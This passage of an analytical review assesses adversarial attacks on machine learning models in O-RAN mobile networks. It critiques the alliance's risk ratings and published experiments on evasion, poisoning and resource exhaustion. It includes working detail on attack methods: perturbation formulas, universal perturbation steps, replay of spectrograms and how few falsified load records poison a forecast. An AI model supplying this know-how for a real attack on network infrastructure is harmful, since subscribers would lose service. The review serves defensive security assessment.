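| Model skewing | 2 | Alters training data or the feedback from which the model learns | High |
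| Transfer learning | 4 | Attacks a model that serves as the starting point for another | 1 High, 3 Medium |
| Energy and latency | 3 | Learns from the model's energy use and delays, or increases them | Medium |
| Evasion | 1 | Alters the input of a model in use | High |

Some entries are specific to mobile networks. For example, one output integrity threat is that an attacker could worsen service for a chosen group of subscribers. Others seem to come from general lists of machine learning threats. The entry on adversarial examples warns of errors in self-driving cars and healthcare, and the risk assessment for evasion mentions tricking an authentication system into admitting unauthorised users.

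The risk assessment assigns a loss of integrity to 24 of the threats, a loss of confidentiality to 17 and a loss of availability to only 3, with some threats assigned two of these losses. By contrast, *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces*, a study of attacks in an open-source O-RAN deployment, cites a finding that 60% of the O-RAN risks identified by 2024 relate to denial of service and degraded performance. The availability count for machine learning is probably low mainly because the assessment classifies false inputs and most poisoning as integrity problems, although they could degrade service just as badly as an attack on availability.

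### Overlapping entries

The 37 entries describe far fewer than 37 distinct attacks. Altering a model's live input appears in three groups:

| Group | Title of the entry | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Testing Data Control | Low | Medium |
| Transfer learning | Adversarial Examples | Low | Medium |
| Evasion | Grey-box based Data Evasion | Medium | High |

The three entries differ slightly. The input manipulation entry also covers backdoors, and the transfer learning entry concerns inputs that fool both the original model and the one built from it. The evasion entry has "grey-box" in its title, while the other two do not specify how much the attacker knows. But an xApp that overwrites signal measurements to mislead another xApp's model could fit under both input manipulation and evasion, so the operator's risk rating would depend on which entry they found first.

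The risk rating for tampering with training data also varies by group. Inserting or modifying training samples is a medium risk under input manipulation, but a high risk under data poisoning and model skewing. The supply chain and transfer learning groups contain further versions of this attack, both rated high. Backdoors appear in four groups, but all these entries are rated medium.

The alliance's analyses have contained duplicate threats before. *Open RAN Security Report*, which compares Open RAN with traditional networks, has an appendix on the duplicates in an earlier edition of the analyses. Duplicates make it risky to draw conclusions from the number of entries. If the alliance split evasion into ten entries, the share of threats to integrity would rise without the networks becoming any less safe.

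### How the alliance rates risk

The O-RAN ALLIANCE rates the severity and likelihood of each threat as low, medium or high. Its main definitions of severity are:

| Severity | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor or unnoticeable effect | Interruption of seconds to hours | Personal data unlikely to identify a subscriber |
| Medium | Changes to some functions | Interruption of hours to days | Personal data that can identify a subscriber |
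| High | Complete change in normal functioning | Interruption of days to weeks | Sensitive data, for example on health or religion |

Confidentiality has its own scale, with trade secrets and master keys at the top. For some threats the alliance also considers how many base station units an attack would affect and whether its specifications already contain suitable controls.

Likelihood depends on factors such as existing controls, the number of exposed interfaces and where an attack can start. Based on the last factor alone, likelihood is high if someone can attack from the internet or another untrusted network, medium if they need direct access to the target, and low if they need administrative or other elevated privileges.

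The alliance then converts both ratings into numbers from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

| | Likelihood 1 (low) | Likelihood 2 (medium) | Likelihood 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 3 (high)** | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |
| **Severity 2 (medium)** | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| **Severity 1 (low)** | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |

All 37 machine learning threats have high severity, and none has high likelihood. Their risk ratings therefore depend only on whether the alliance rated their likelihood low or medium. It rated the likelihood medium for 17 threats, which are therefore high risks, and low for the other 20, which are medium risks.

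### Problems with the ratings

The uniform severity rating is hard to reconcile with the definitions. In the power-saving example, the attack at peak load lasts 15 minutes. That is low severity on the availability scale, which measures how long an interruption lasts, not how many people it affects. It might be medium on the integrity scale. The alliance does acknowledge that severity varies strongly with the use case and deployment, and advises operators to do their own analysis.

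The catalogue's high risk rating for membership inference is also doubtful. An attacker who learns that a certain phone used a certain cell has obtained location data, which the alliance's own note lists as personal data of medium severity. Combined with the medium likelihood the alliance assigns, that severity would give a score of 4, which is a medium risk.

The alliance justifies most of its likelihood ratings by the sophistication an attacker would need, but it defines likelihood by where the attack starts and what privileges it requires. These criteria can conflict. A phone needs no privileges to send false measurements, but its owner might need considerable skill to choose them. The alliance also gives black-box, grey-box and white-box data poisoning the same likelihood, but for model inversion it rates the white-box version as less likely.

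The method also includes a rule that likelihood should be at least medium, because O-RAN follows zero trust principles and the alliance argues that operators must therefore expect attackers inside the network. The alliance didn't apply this rule to the machine learning threats. If it had, the 20 threats with low likelihood would have moved up to medium and all 37 would be high risks, so the ratings would not help an operator decide what to fix first.

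Version 5 dates from December 2024, and some of its reasons are out of date. For the two output integrity threats, the O-RAN ALLIANCE noted that it had not yet specified security for training data, trained models or predictions. By February 2026, its mandatory requirements included protecting model integrity and preventing data poisoning. It also planned to revise its risk analysis during 2026 to account for newer controls, which could lower some ratings.

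### Scoring attacks by capability

Habler and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure, which rates a chosen attacker against a chosen application:

1. Describe the application.
2. Choose the deployment scenario and the attacker.
3. Rate the impact of each of the seven threat categories.
4. Answer a set of questions about what the attacker can do and know. Each answer becomes a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a stronger attacker.
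5. Look up which capabilities each attack technique needs, which threats it can cause and how effective it was in earlier research.
6. Calculate the risk of each technique.
7. Rank the techniques.
8. Choose countermeasures for the highest risks.

The risk is the product of three numbers:

*Risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood*

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1. Likelihood is the average of the attacker's scores for the capabilities that the technique requires:

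*Likelihood = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n*

Habler and colleagues apply the procedure to traffic steering in the scenario where training runs on the non-real-time controller and inference on the near-real-time controller. The attacker controls one or more phones. The next table gives some of the results. If a technique could cause more than one threat, the table shows the higher of its two scores.

| Technique | Effectiveness | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
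|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box poisoning | 1 | 10 | 0.790 | 7.90 |
| White-box evasion | 1 | 10 | 0.729 | 7.29 |
| White-box resource exhaustion | 1 | 8 | 0.688 | 5.50 |
| Evasion through a surrogate | 0.8 | 10 | 0.657 | 5.26 |
| Evasion using the model's decisions | 0.5 | 10 | 0.729 | 3.64 |
| Extraction using the model's decisions | 0.3 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.41 |

White-box poisoning comes first because the researchers consider it very easy for a phone to influence the training data. The network collects measurements from phones and continually retrains the model on them. HopSkipJump, the technique they demonstrated, is in the fifth row.

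The three highest scores depend on the assumption that the owner of a phone can obtain the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Habler and colleagues assume that the owner knows only the model's task and has access only to its decisions. In the questionnaire, they answer that the model is not based on a publicly available one, but that an attacker might be able to download it because O-RAN is open. They give model access the full score of 1. Open specifications and open-source reference software don't make an operator's trained model public, so this score seems much too high for a commercial network.

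The impact score for evasion is also questionable. The researchers assign 6 to attacks that cause wrong outputs for inputs the attacker selects and 10 to attacks that cause wrong outputs for every input. Evasion by a phone fits the score of 6, since the phone can alter only its own signal and the model stays the same. Lowering the impact from 10 to 6 would reduce the score for white-box evasion from 7.29 to 4.37. A jammer that disturbed many phones at once might justify an impact between 6 and 10.

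Extraction has the lowest score in the table because the researchers count only the harm to the model's owner. But a copied model can serve as the surrogate for evasion, which scores 5.26. The procedure rates each technique separately, so the scores leave out an attack's value as preparation for another.

### Why an average is a poor likelihood

Suppose an attack needs two capabilities, and the attacker scores 0.5 on each. The likelihood is the average score, 0.5. If the attack also needs a third capability, on which the attacker scores 1, the likelihood rises to 0.67, even though an extra requirement can't make the attack easier.

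The published likelihood score for white-box evasion, 0.729, is the average of seven numbers: 0.4 for getting past basic data checks, 0.5 for working out the features, 0.8 for manipulating live data, 1 for access to the model, 1 for triggering the attack remotely, 0.6 for seeing the model's decisions and 0.8 for knowing the raw data. If these were independent probabilities and the attacker needed all seven, the chance of success would be their product, about 0.08.

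These values are not probabilities, so 0.08 is no better as an estimate, but the choice between averaging and multiplying can change the result almost tenfold. The tool also seems to apply a rule that the published formula lacks. It gives a risk of zero to techniques that need the model's confidence scores, which a phone can't see, whereas the formula alone would only lower their average. The rule is sensible and would presumably remove the white-box attacks from the list if the phone had no access to the model.

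### One threat rated by both methods

Consider a phone whose owner uses a surrogate to find a signal that makes good service look poor. The two methods rate this threat as follows:

| Method | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN ALLIANCE | Severity | High (3) | Judgement about the effect on the model |
| O-RAN ALLIANCE | Likelihood | Medium (2) or low (1), depending on the entry | Judgement about the skill required |
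| O-RAN ALLIANCE | **Risk** | **6 (high) or 3 (medium)** | Multiplication |
| Habler and colleagues | Impact | 6 | Judgement about the effect on users |
| Habler and colleagues | Likelihood | 0.657 | Average of judgements about the phone's capabilities |
| Habler and colleagues | Effectiveness | 0.8 | Judgement from earlier research |
| Habler and colleagues | **Risk** | **3.15 out of 10** | Multiplication |

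Someone else could apply the same definitions and reach either the lowest possible risk score, 1, or the highest, 9. One phone that causes a few unnecessary handovers has a minor effect on the network, which would be low severity on the O-RAN ALLIANCE's integrity scale. Combined with low likelihood, this gives a score of 1. But the air interface is open to anyone with a phone, and an attack that starts from an untrusted network counts as high likelihood. Combined with the catalogue's high severity, this gives a score of 9.

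With Habler and colleagues' method, two assessors can at least see where they disagree, because each answer has its own score. An operator can also check several of the answers, such as whether the model file is public, which measurements the phone can change and whether the platform validates them. The operator can test how often inputs prepared on a surrogate fool the real model, instead of relying on an effectiveness score from research that may have used image classifiers. The impact score remains a judgement, but measuring throughput at different times of day would give it a better basis.

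### Estimating likelihood without incidents

Both methods estimate how hard an attack would be, not how often attacks happen. Many easy attacks are rare because the attacker gains nothing from them, while a state agency might spend years on a difficult one.

In its one attempt to predict intruders' behaviour, the O-RAN ALLIANCE assigns high likelihood to reconnaissance and medium likelihood to damaging attacks. It reasons that intruders prefer reconnaissance because damage is easy to detect. This reasoning is plausible when comparing an xApp that copies telemetry with one that shuts down a cell. It is less plausible for slow poisoning, which damages the model but may be as hard to notice as copying data.

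The absence of known attacks on models in live O-RAN networks is weak evidence of how often they occur. If attacks occurred at a constant rate and operators detected all of them, observing none in *N* network-years would put the rate below about 3/*N* per network-year with 95% confidence. After 100 network-years without an attack, the upper limit would be about 0.03 attacks per network-year. But the total number of network-years is unknown, and operators may not recognise every attack.

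An operator can still estimate part of the risk by splitting it into three factors:

*Expected loss = chance that an attacker gains access × chance that the attack then succeeds × loss if it succeeds*

A laboratory test can measure the second factor for a given attacker, such as an rApp with write access to load figures. Traffic records can provide the third, including how it differs between night and peak. Only the first factor requires incident data, and records of supply chain breaches in other industries might give a rough range for it. The operator can still compare two attacks that start from the same access, because the first factor is the same for both. For example, if a compromised rApp could either falsify load figures at peak or slowly poison the next model, the operator can find out which would do more damage without knowing how likely the compromise is.

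## Attacks at the near-real-time controller

On the near-real-time controller, a malicious xApp can often reach a model's live input but not its training data, which makes evasion the most direct attack. The controller's loops take at most 1 second, so a new decision soon replaces each wrong one. Gajjar and colleagues conclude that the attacker must keep altering the input with precise timing to have a lasting effect. The short deadline also makes resource exhaustion attractive, since late answers have little use.

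### The mathematics of evasion

Let *x* be the model's input, such as a list of measurements or the pixels of an image, and *f(x)* the model's decision. The attacker looks for a change δ that alters the decision and stays within the perturbation budget ε. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong decision, while a targeted attack requires a particular decision *t*:

*Untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

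*Targeted: f(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

The double bars stand for the size of the change. For most of the attacks below, this is the largest change to any single value, so ε = 0.1 lets every value change by up to 0.1.

The fast gradient sign method finds such a change in one step. It uses the model's loss *J(x, y)*, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the answer *y*. The gradient of the loss shows, for each input value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the full ε in the useful direction:

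*Untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), where y is the correct answer*

*Targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)), where t is the answer the attacker wants*

Projected gradient descent repeats this with smaller steps. After each step, it pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from the original. It usually finds a better change, but takes longer.

Both methods tailor the change to one input. A universal perturbation is a single change *u* that works on most inputs:

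*P( f(x + u) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ζ, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε*

Here ζ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. Gajjar and colleagues compute *u* from recorded inputs:

1. Start with *u* = 0.
2. Add *u* to a recorded input. If the decision changes, go on to the next input.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that would alter the decision, and add it to *u*.
4. If *u* now exceeds ε, reduce it to the limit.
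5. Repeat until *u* works on the desired share of inputs.

All of this can happen before the attack. During the attack, the xApp only has to add *u* to each new input.

### A small example

Suppose an interference classifier uses two measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1: signal quality *s* and block error rate *b* (the share of data blocks that arrive with errors). It reports interference if the score *z* = 3*b* − 2*s* is above 0. The numbers are invented.

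For *s* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.35, the score is 0.25, so the classifier correctly detects interference. An attacker can hide the interference by raising *s* and lowering *b*. With ε = 0.06, the values become 0.46 and 0.29, the score falls to −0.05, and the classifier labels the signal clean. The next table applies the same change to other inputs.

| *s* | *b* | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
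| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Interference missed |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Interference missed |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.10 | Interference still detected |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 | −1.60 | Clean signal, still correct |

The change works as a universal perturbation for mild interference, but hiding the severe case in the third row would require ε above 0.28. In a simple model like this one, a fixed change always pushes the score in the same direction, so it can hide interference or cause false alarms but not both, as the fourth row illustrates.

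The attack gets easier as the number of input values grows. Here the score falls by 5ε because the absolute values of the two weights add up to 5. If a classifier used an image of 16,384 pixels and gave each a weight of 0.01, the weights would add up to about 164, so a change of 0.01 per pixel would shift the score by about 1.6.

### The white-box experiments of 2023 and 2024

In the early experiments on interference classification, the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. For *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) built an xApp that sorts images of radio signals by type of interference. A malicious xApp altered the images in a shared database before the classifier read them.

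Without an attack, the classifier was right 98.5% of the time on recorded signals of four types and 99.9% of the time on synthetic 5G signals of three types. The iterative attack reduced accuracy on the synthetic signals to zero at ε = 0.04, whereas guessing would be right a third of the time. The one-step attack with a large ε only reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

The base station switched to a more robust but slower way of encoding data if the classifier classified the interference as a signal that sweeps across frequencies, and changed frequency if it classified the interference as a steady tone. A wrong classification therefore led to the wrong remedy. With ε = 0.05, network capacity fell and the number of lost bits rose. But the base station and its users existed only in a MATLAB simulation, so the experiment shows how the harm would arise but gives little indication of how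 large it would be on a real network.

In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues moved the attack to real radio equipment. Their testbed had one base station, one user device, a jammer and a near-real-time controller. They tested two versions of the classifier, one that reads spectrograms and one that reads signal quality, throughput, block error rate and coding scheme.

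| | Spectrograms | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Greyscale image of 10 ms of signal | 15 successive readings of four measurements |
| Number of input values | 16,384 | 60 |
| Model parameters | 163,922 | 6,546 |
| Accuracy without attack | 98% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 0% | 3.7% |

The attacks had more effect on the spectrograms. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of input values, which fits the arithmetic above.

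The measurement-based version is more representative of real networks, although its effects are slightly smaller. Chiejina and colleagues explain that a spectrogram xApp needs raw signal samples, which are available only if the distributed unit does the lowest level of signal processing. The O-RAN ALLIANCE assigns that processing to the radio unit, and the controller receives mainly measurements.

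It is also unclear which attack produced the 0% accuracy. The researchers describe a targeted attack that makes the classifier report a clean signal even when the jammer is active. Clean signals would still be classified correctly under this attack, so accuracy on equal numbers of clean and jammed signals could not fall much below 50%. Either they tested only jammed signals or the attack was untargeted. Their formula for the iterative attack is the untargeted one, and their targeted one-step formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus. An operator would want to know which attack was used, because missed jammers do more harm than false alarms.

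The researchers measured the effect on the network by sending data from the device to the base station for 180 seconds, with the jammer on for the second half. With ε = 0.1, both attacks reduced throughput and increased block errors. The one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step one, probably because it altered the latest data sooner. The jammer was powerful, and the researchers say weaker interference needs further study.

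### The black-box attack over the air

Gajjar and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on a similar testbed, but with an attacker who prepares the input changes on a cloned model. The next table shows the spectrogram classifier's accuracy when the cloned model is a DenseNet, and the average distance between the original and altered inputs.

| ε | Accuracy, tailored | Average distance, tailored | Accuracy, universal | Average distance, universal |
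|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.918 | 0.050 | 0.994 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.100 | 0.988 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.662 | 0.194 | 0.892 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.398 | 0.277 | 0.745 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.413 | 0.373 | 0.159 |

At the same ε, tailored changes do more damage than universal ones, but they also alter the input much more. Gajjar and colleagues therefore compare tailored changes at ε = 0.2 with universal ones at ε = 0.5, which have a smaller average distance. The universal changes worked better with the DenseNet, MobileNet and one-layer surrogates. With ResNet, the tailored changes reduced accuracy to 0.503 and the universal ones only to 0.764, which contradicts the paper's claim that universal changes worked better with every cloned model. Tailored changes also did better when the surrogate shared the target's architecture, reducing accuracy to 0.058 compared with 0.358 for universal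 changes.

For the network test, the researchers again used a jammer and measured throughput, block errors and the coding scheme. Without an attack, the xApp detected the interference and had the base station adapt its coding. Under the universal attack, the xApp often missed the interference, so the base station kept a fixed coding scheme, block errors rose and throughput fell. The tailored attack had an inconsistent effect because it was often too slow. The researchers present these results as distribution curves without stating averages or the ε used, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

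The researchers used MobileNet for this test because computing tailored changes with DenseNet took too long. But speed doesn't matter for a universal change, which the attacker computes in advance, so the test could have used the stronger universal attack from DenseNet. At ε = 0.5, the MobileNet version left accuracy at 0.598, above the 0.5 that the researchers count as a successful attack.

An accuracy of 0.598 could still be a serious failure, because about 40% of the classifier's answers would be wrong. On equal numbers of clean and jammed signals, it would miss about 80% of the jammers if nearly all of the errors were missed jammers, but none if they were all false alarms. Researchers should therefore report missed jammers and false alarms separately.

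Hiding interference from the classifier does harm only when there is interference to hide, so the attacker must control an xApp with write access and either have a jammer near the base station or wait for interference from another source. Base stations normally adapt their coding to the channel without help from an xApp, so an operator who left that mechanism on would probably suffer less than the testbed did.

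### Computing the change in time

Gajjar and colleagues measured how long an attacker needs to compute one tailored change with the one-step method. It took 1.4058 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet. They report that the attacker would miss 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms. They don't state how often a new spectrogram arrives, but an interval of 0.5 seconds reproduces both figures almost exactly:

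*Share missed = 1 − interval / computing time*

*MobileNet: 1 − 0.5 / 1.4058 = 64.4%*

*DenseNet: 1 − 0.5 / 4 = 87.5%*

This interval is plausible, since Chiejina and colleagues measured 545.7 milliseconds for the whole spectrogram loop:

| Step | Spectrograms | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.39 ms |
| Forward data for processing | 132.68 ms | 0.02 ms |
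| Process and store data | 97.02 ms | 1.07 ms |
| Run the model | 44.03 ms | 2.35 ms |
| Send the decision | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
| **Total** | **545.7 ms** | **55.84 ms** |

The calculation of missed inputs overestimates the attacker's success because it includes every spectrogram the attacker can process, even if the change isn't ready in time. If the classifier reads each spectrogram within half a second, a change that takes 4 seconds is too late for all of them. The attacker could only write the altered old spectrogram over a newer one, which would work only if the classifier accepted it.

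The measurement version leaves an attacker even less time. Each loop takes 55.84 milliseconds, so an attacker whose method takes 4 seconds would fall more than 70 decisions behind. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because adding it to an input takes almost no time.

But tailored attacks can sometimes be fast enough for this controller. Chiejina and colleagues disrupted their network with both the one-step and five-step methods. They computed the changes on the target model, which is small and takes 44 milliseconds to classify a spectrogram. Computing a gradient takes at least as long as a classification, so five steps on the same hardware would take at least 220 milliseconds, which might still be fast enough.

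The delay in the 2025 experiment therefore comes mainly from the large image recognition networks used as surrogates. An attacker who knew the target's architecture could train a small surrogate, and an attacker with faster hardware might be able to use a large surrogate. A security test should not rule out tailored attacks on the basis of the 4-second figure.

### Is ε = 0.5 a small change?

The attacks in these experiments are supposed to make small changes, but whether ε = 0.5 is small depends on the scale of the data. Gajjar and colleagues don't state the scale, but their results suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The one-step method moves every pixel by ε unless the pixel reaches the end of the scale. The average distance for DenseNet is 0.050 at ε = 0.05 but only 0.413 at ε = 0.5, so many pixels seem to have reached the end.

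On that scale, ε = 0.5 lets a pixel change from black to mid-grey. The universal perturbation is smaller than this budget allows, with an average distance of 0.159, or about 16% of the scale.

This reading assumes that the distance is an average change per pixel, but the paper's formula defines it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each spectrogram has 49,152 values, so changing all of them by 0.05 would give a distance of about 11 by that formula, not the reported 0.050.

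Other evidence suggests that these changes are large. Chiejina and colleagues write that a person can clearly see the difference in a spectrogram at ε = 0.03. Gajjar and colleagues show a spectrogram that fooled the classifier with a universal perturbation from MobileNet at ε = 0.05. But the classifier's accuracy was still 0.993 at that ε, so such successes were rare.

Converting ε into physical units is helpful for measurements. If the model's scale for signal quality covers 30 decibels, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 3 decibels, which normal fading could explain. An ε of 0.5 allows a change of 15 decibels, which would look odd if throughput and block error rate didn't change accordingly.

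Nobody looks at spectrograms as they pass through the controller, so the visibility of a change matters only if an automatic check can detect it. Without such a check, an attacker with write access doesn't need a small change or any machine learning. The malicious xApp could mount a replay attack by recording clean spectrograms and writing them over the new ones while the jammer is active. Copying a file is fast enough for the control loop. The experiments would be more informative if they compared evasion with replay, since evasion is worth the effort only where replay fails. Replay might fail if the controller checks the age of its data or compares it with other measurements.

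### Attacks on traffic steering

The best-known analysis of a malicious xApp that attacks traffic steering, by Dayaratne and colleagues, describes what an xApp with broad access could do to the chain of applications that predict service quality and move devices. It contains no experiment, so it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed or how many users it would affect.

Habler and colleagues ran an experiment based on the scenario described earlier, in which a phone makes good service look poor. The phone adjusts its signal until the network moves it to another cell. Such phones could waste the controller's resources and cause so many alerts that operators start to ignore them.

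After its first search between two inputs with different ratings, HopSkipJump uses more queries to estimate the direction of the boundary between the ratings and moves the input accordingly. It repeats this to find an altered input closer to the original.

However, the experiment ran offline on simulator data, and it gave the attacker the training records and ratings, which a real phone wouldn't have. The target was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Habler and colleagues show one successful example and give no success rate.

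HopSkipJump might also produce an input that describes a situation a phone can't create. The model's inputs include the load of the cell and the times of its reports, as well as the phone's signal strength, and HopSkipJump can change any of them unless the researcher fixes some in advance. Habler and colleagues don't say that they fixed any.

A search from a real phone would also be slow. If it took 1,000 decisions and the phone could trigger one per second, it would last about 17 minutes, and changes in cell load during that time would interfere with the search.

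Habler and colleagues assigned the correct ratings by applying expert thresholds to the measurements. The altered signal was excellent by those thresholds, but the model rated it poor. The attack thus exploited a mismatch between the model and the rules it was supposed to learn. An operator could automatically compare the model's ratings with those from the thresholds and flag the phones on which they disagree.

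*Rogue Cell* uses the same search method with an attacker better suited to it. One or two base stations falsify their own performance reports to attract more devices. In the experiment, a simulator simulates the network and sends reports to the open-source controller. The monitoring xApp stores them, and the traffic steering process produces a handover request. Runs with and without the attack start from identical conditions.

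In this design, unlike in the phone experiment, false reports can lead to handovers. The attacker also controls all of a cell's reports rather than only a phone's signal. Such attackers are rarer, because compromising or operating a base station is much harder than buying a phone.

### Attacks through real radio signals

An attacker without access to the controller could try to alter a model's input by transmitting radio signals. The closest example Gajjar and colleagues cite is RAFA, a 2023 framework by Liu and colleagues that used specially shaped low-power signals to mislead machine learning systems for communication and sensing, without access to the models' internals. This supports the idea that an attacker can cause evasion over the air, but RAFA targeted wireless systems in general, not xApps.

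Other researchers have assumed false radio measurements without showing that a transmitter can produce them. According to Gajjar and colleagues, Ergu and colleagues (2024) found that spoofed signal power and altered channel data could greatly reduce users' data rates when a reinforcement learning model allocated resources. A related study of connected vehicles found that attacks increased packet loss. In both studies, the attacker had full access to the model.

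An attacker with a transmitter also has less control over a spectrogram than one with write access to a database. The one-step method brightens some pixels and darkens others. A radio attacker can easily brighten a pixel by adding energy at that frequency and time, but darkening one means canceling part of the existing signal, which requires very precise timing and knowledge of the radio channel. An ε from a database experiment therefore doesn't show how much power a radio attacker would need, or whether the attack would work at all.

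### Slowing the controller down

Habler and colleagues describe two basic ways to exhaust a model's resources. An attacker who knows the model can use its gradients to find inputs that produce high values throughout the neural network, which defeats hardware shortcuts that save time on low values. An attacker who can only query the model can time its responses and use a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary and recombine the slowest inputs. Either attacker can also prepare the inputs on a surrogate model.

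Chiejina and colleagues' timings suggest that slowing the model down would be an inefficient way to disrupt their interference classifier. The spectrogram loop has about 454 milliseconds to spare before it exceeds 1 second. The model takes only 44 milliseconds, so an attacker would have to make the model about 11 times slower. The model in the measurement version would have to become about 400 times slower.

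Communication is an easier target. Receiving and forwarding the signal samples takes 405 milliseconds, so slightly more than doubling that time would exceed the 1-second limit without the attacker tampering with the model.

Control loops that run more often can tolerate less slowdown. The anomaly detector in Habler and colleagues' traffic steering example runs every 10 milliseconds. If its model took 2.35 milliseconds per run, as the measurement classifier does, a fivefold slowdown would make each run take longer than that interval.

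Dayaratne and colleagues describe two attacks on the shared parts of the controller. A malicious xApp could flood the message router with subscription requests, preventing legitimate xApps from subscribing to the data they need. It could also send many contradictory requests to the conflict manager, the component that decides between incompatible instructions from different xApps. The second attack is harder because the attacker has to understand the rules for resolving conflicts.

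Both attacks would work against xApps without models, since neither exploits a weakness in machine learning. But evasion can have a similar effect, because the phone that makes good service look poor also creates extra work for the controller.

### Why deceive a model at all?

The malicious xApp in Dayaratne and colleagues' threat model can send control instructions over E2. It could move devices to a crowded cell directly, so it is unclear why an attacker would use it to deceive the traffic steering model instead.

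Often it wouldn't. The simplest attack depends on what the xApp may do:

| The xApp's permission | Simplest way to disrupt the service |
|---|---|
| Send E2 instructions | Send a harmful instruction |
| Overwrite another model's output | Write a false prediction |
| Overwrite another model's input | Replay old data, or evasion if checks prevent this |
| Read only | None; it can collect data for a later attack |

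Deception is most useful to an xApp that lacks control permissions. A monitoring xApp, for example, must write measurements for other xApps to read, but doesn't need permission to issue handovers. By falsifying those measurements, it can cause the traffic steering xApp to issue handovers that the monitoring xApp couldn't issue itself.

A malicious xApp can also hide its role by falsifying another xApp's input. The legitimate xApp then sends the harmful instruction, and the operator may spend weeks looking for a fault in that xApp's model. If the malicious xApp shut down a busy slice directly, the controller's logs might show it as the sender. Falsifying the input hides the attacker only if the operator doesn't record who changed the data.

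The objection that evasion is unnecessary therefore holds for xApps with broad control permissions, unless they need to stay hidden. It doesn't apply to phones, jammers and rogue cells, because they can't send instructions through the controller. The experiments on malicious xApps would be more useful if researchers reported whether the attacker had control permissions and compared the damage from evasion with the damage from a direct instruction.

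### Models inside the central and distributed units

Some decisions are needed sooner than either controller can make them, so the model has to run inside the base station. Researchers use the name dApps, by analogy with xApps, for applications that run on the central and distributed units. In 2022 Habler and colleagues wrote that applications for these units had yet to be developed, and noted that the radio unit did not support machine learning components.

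Moving a model to the distributed unit changes who can attack it. The interference classifiers in the experiments read their input from a database on the controller, where another xApp could overwrite it. A classifier in the distributed unit could analyse the samples where they arrive, so a malicious xApp would have no stored copy to alter. An attacker could still transmit interfering signals, alter traffic on the open fronthaul, or compromise software on the unit. Habler and colleagues estimate that a malicious developer of the unit's platform could obtain the features and confidence scores of a model that runs there.

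The short deadline would rule out most of the tailored attacks described above. Even the small spectrogram classifier needed 44 milliseconds per image on the testbed's server, so it would be too slow for a 10-millisecond loop without faster hardware or a simpler design. The measurement classifier took 2.35 milliseconds and would fit, but an attacker who had to compute a gradient for it would have only a few milliseconds left. A universal perturbation or a crude jammer is therefore more likely.

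None of the experiments above attacked a model inside these units, so the accuracy figures for xApps don't apply to them. The input would be different, the attacker would usually need a different means of access, and an error could affect hundreds of scheduling decisions before a controller with a 1-second loop could react.

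## Attacks at the non-real-time controller

The non-real-time controller manages model training, pools telemetry from many cells, and makes decisions that can remain in effect for minutes or hours. An attacker there has more time to prepare than one on the near-real-time controller, and the damage can last longer.

A power-saving rApp that decides every 15 minutes leaves a mistake in place 900 times as long as an xApp that decides every second. Gajjar and colleagues add that the effects of small changes can build up over such periods. But the long interval also gives an engineer or an automatic check time to review an order to switch off a busy cell, which is hardly possible in a 1-second loop.

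Training matters even more than duration, because a false load figure in a training set can affect every decision the next model makes, in every cell that uses it. Training takes place on the non-real-time controller in three of Habler and colleagues' five deployment scenarios.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

Poisoning is harder to calculate than evasion because the model itself changes with the data. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, describe an approach with an outer and an inner loop, which is usually written like this:

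*Outer problem: choose the false records P that maximise L(θ̂, V)*

*Inner problem: θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(θ, T ∪ P)*

*T* is the honest training data, θ the model's weights, and *L* the loss. *V* contains the situations in which the attacker wants the model to fail, such as busy evenings. In the inner problem, the operator trains the best possible model on a dataset that includes the false records. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the false records so that this model performs badly on *V*. The attacker can usually change only a limited number of records.

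The attacker would have to retrain the model to test each set of false records exactly. Lacava and colleagues point out that the method requires complete access to the model and the dataset. Cruder poisoning needs much less access.

Suppose a cell's load at 6 p.m. is 60% every day, and the power-saving rApp lets the cell sleep if it forecasts less than 20%. The attacker reports 5% instead of 60% on *k* days. If the forecast is the average of the past 40 days, the inner problem has a simple solution, because the average is the number that minimises the squared error on those records:

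*Forecast = (60 × (40 − k) + 5 × k) / 40*

The forecast falls below 20% once 30 of the 40 records are false. If the rApp instead adapts faster, giving the newest record a weight of 30% and its previous forecast a weight of 70%, four false records reduce the forecast to 18.2%.

| Forecasting method | False days needed | Wrong forecasts after the last false day |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past 40 days | 30 | 11 |
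| 30% newest record, 70% previous forecast | 4 | 1 |

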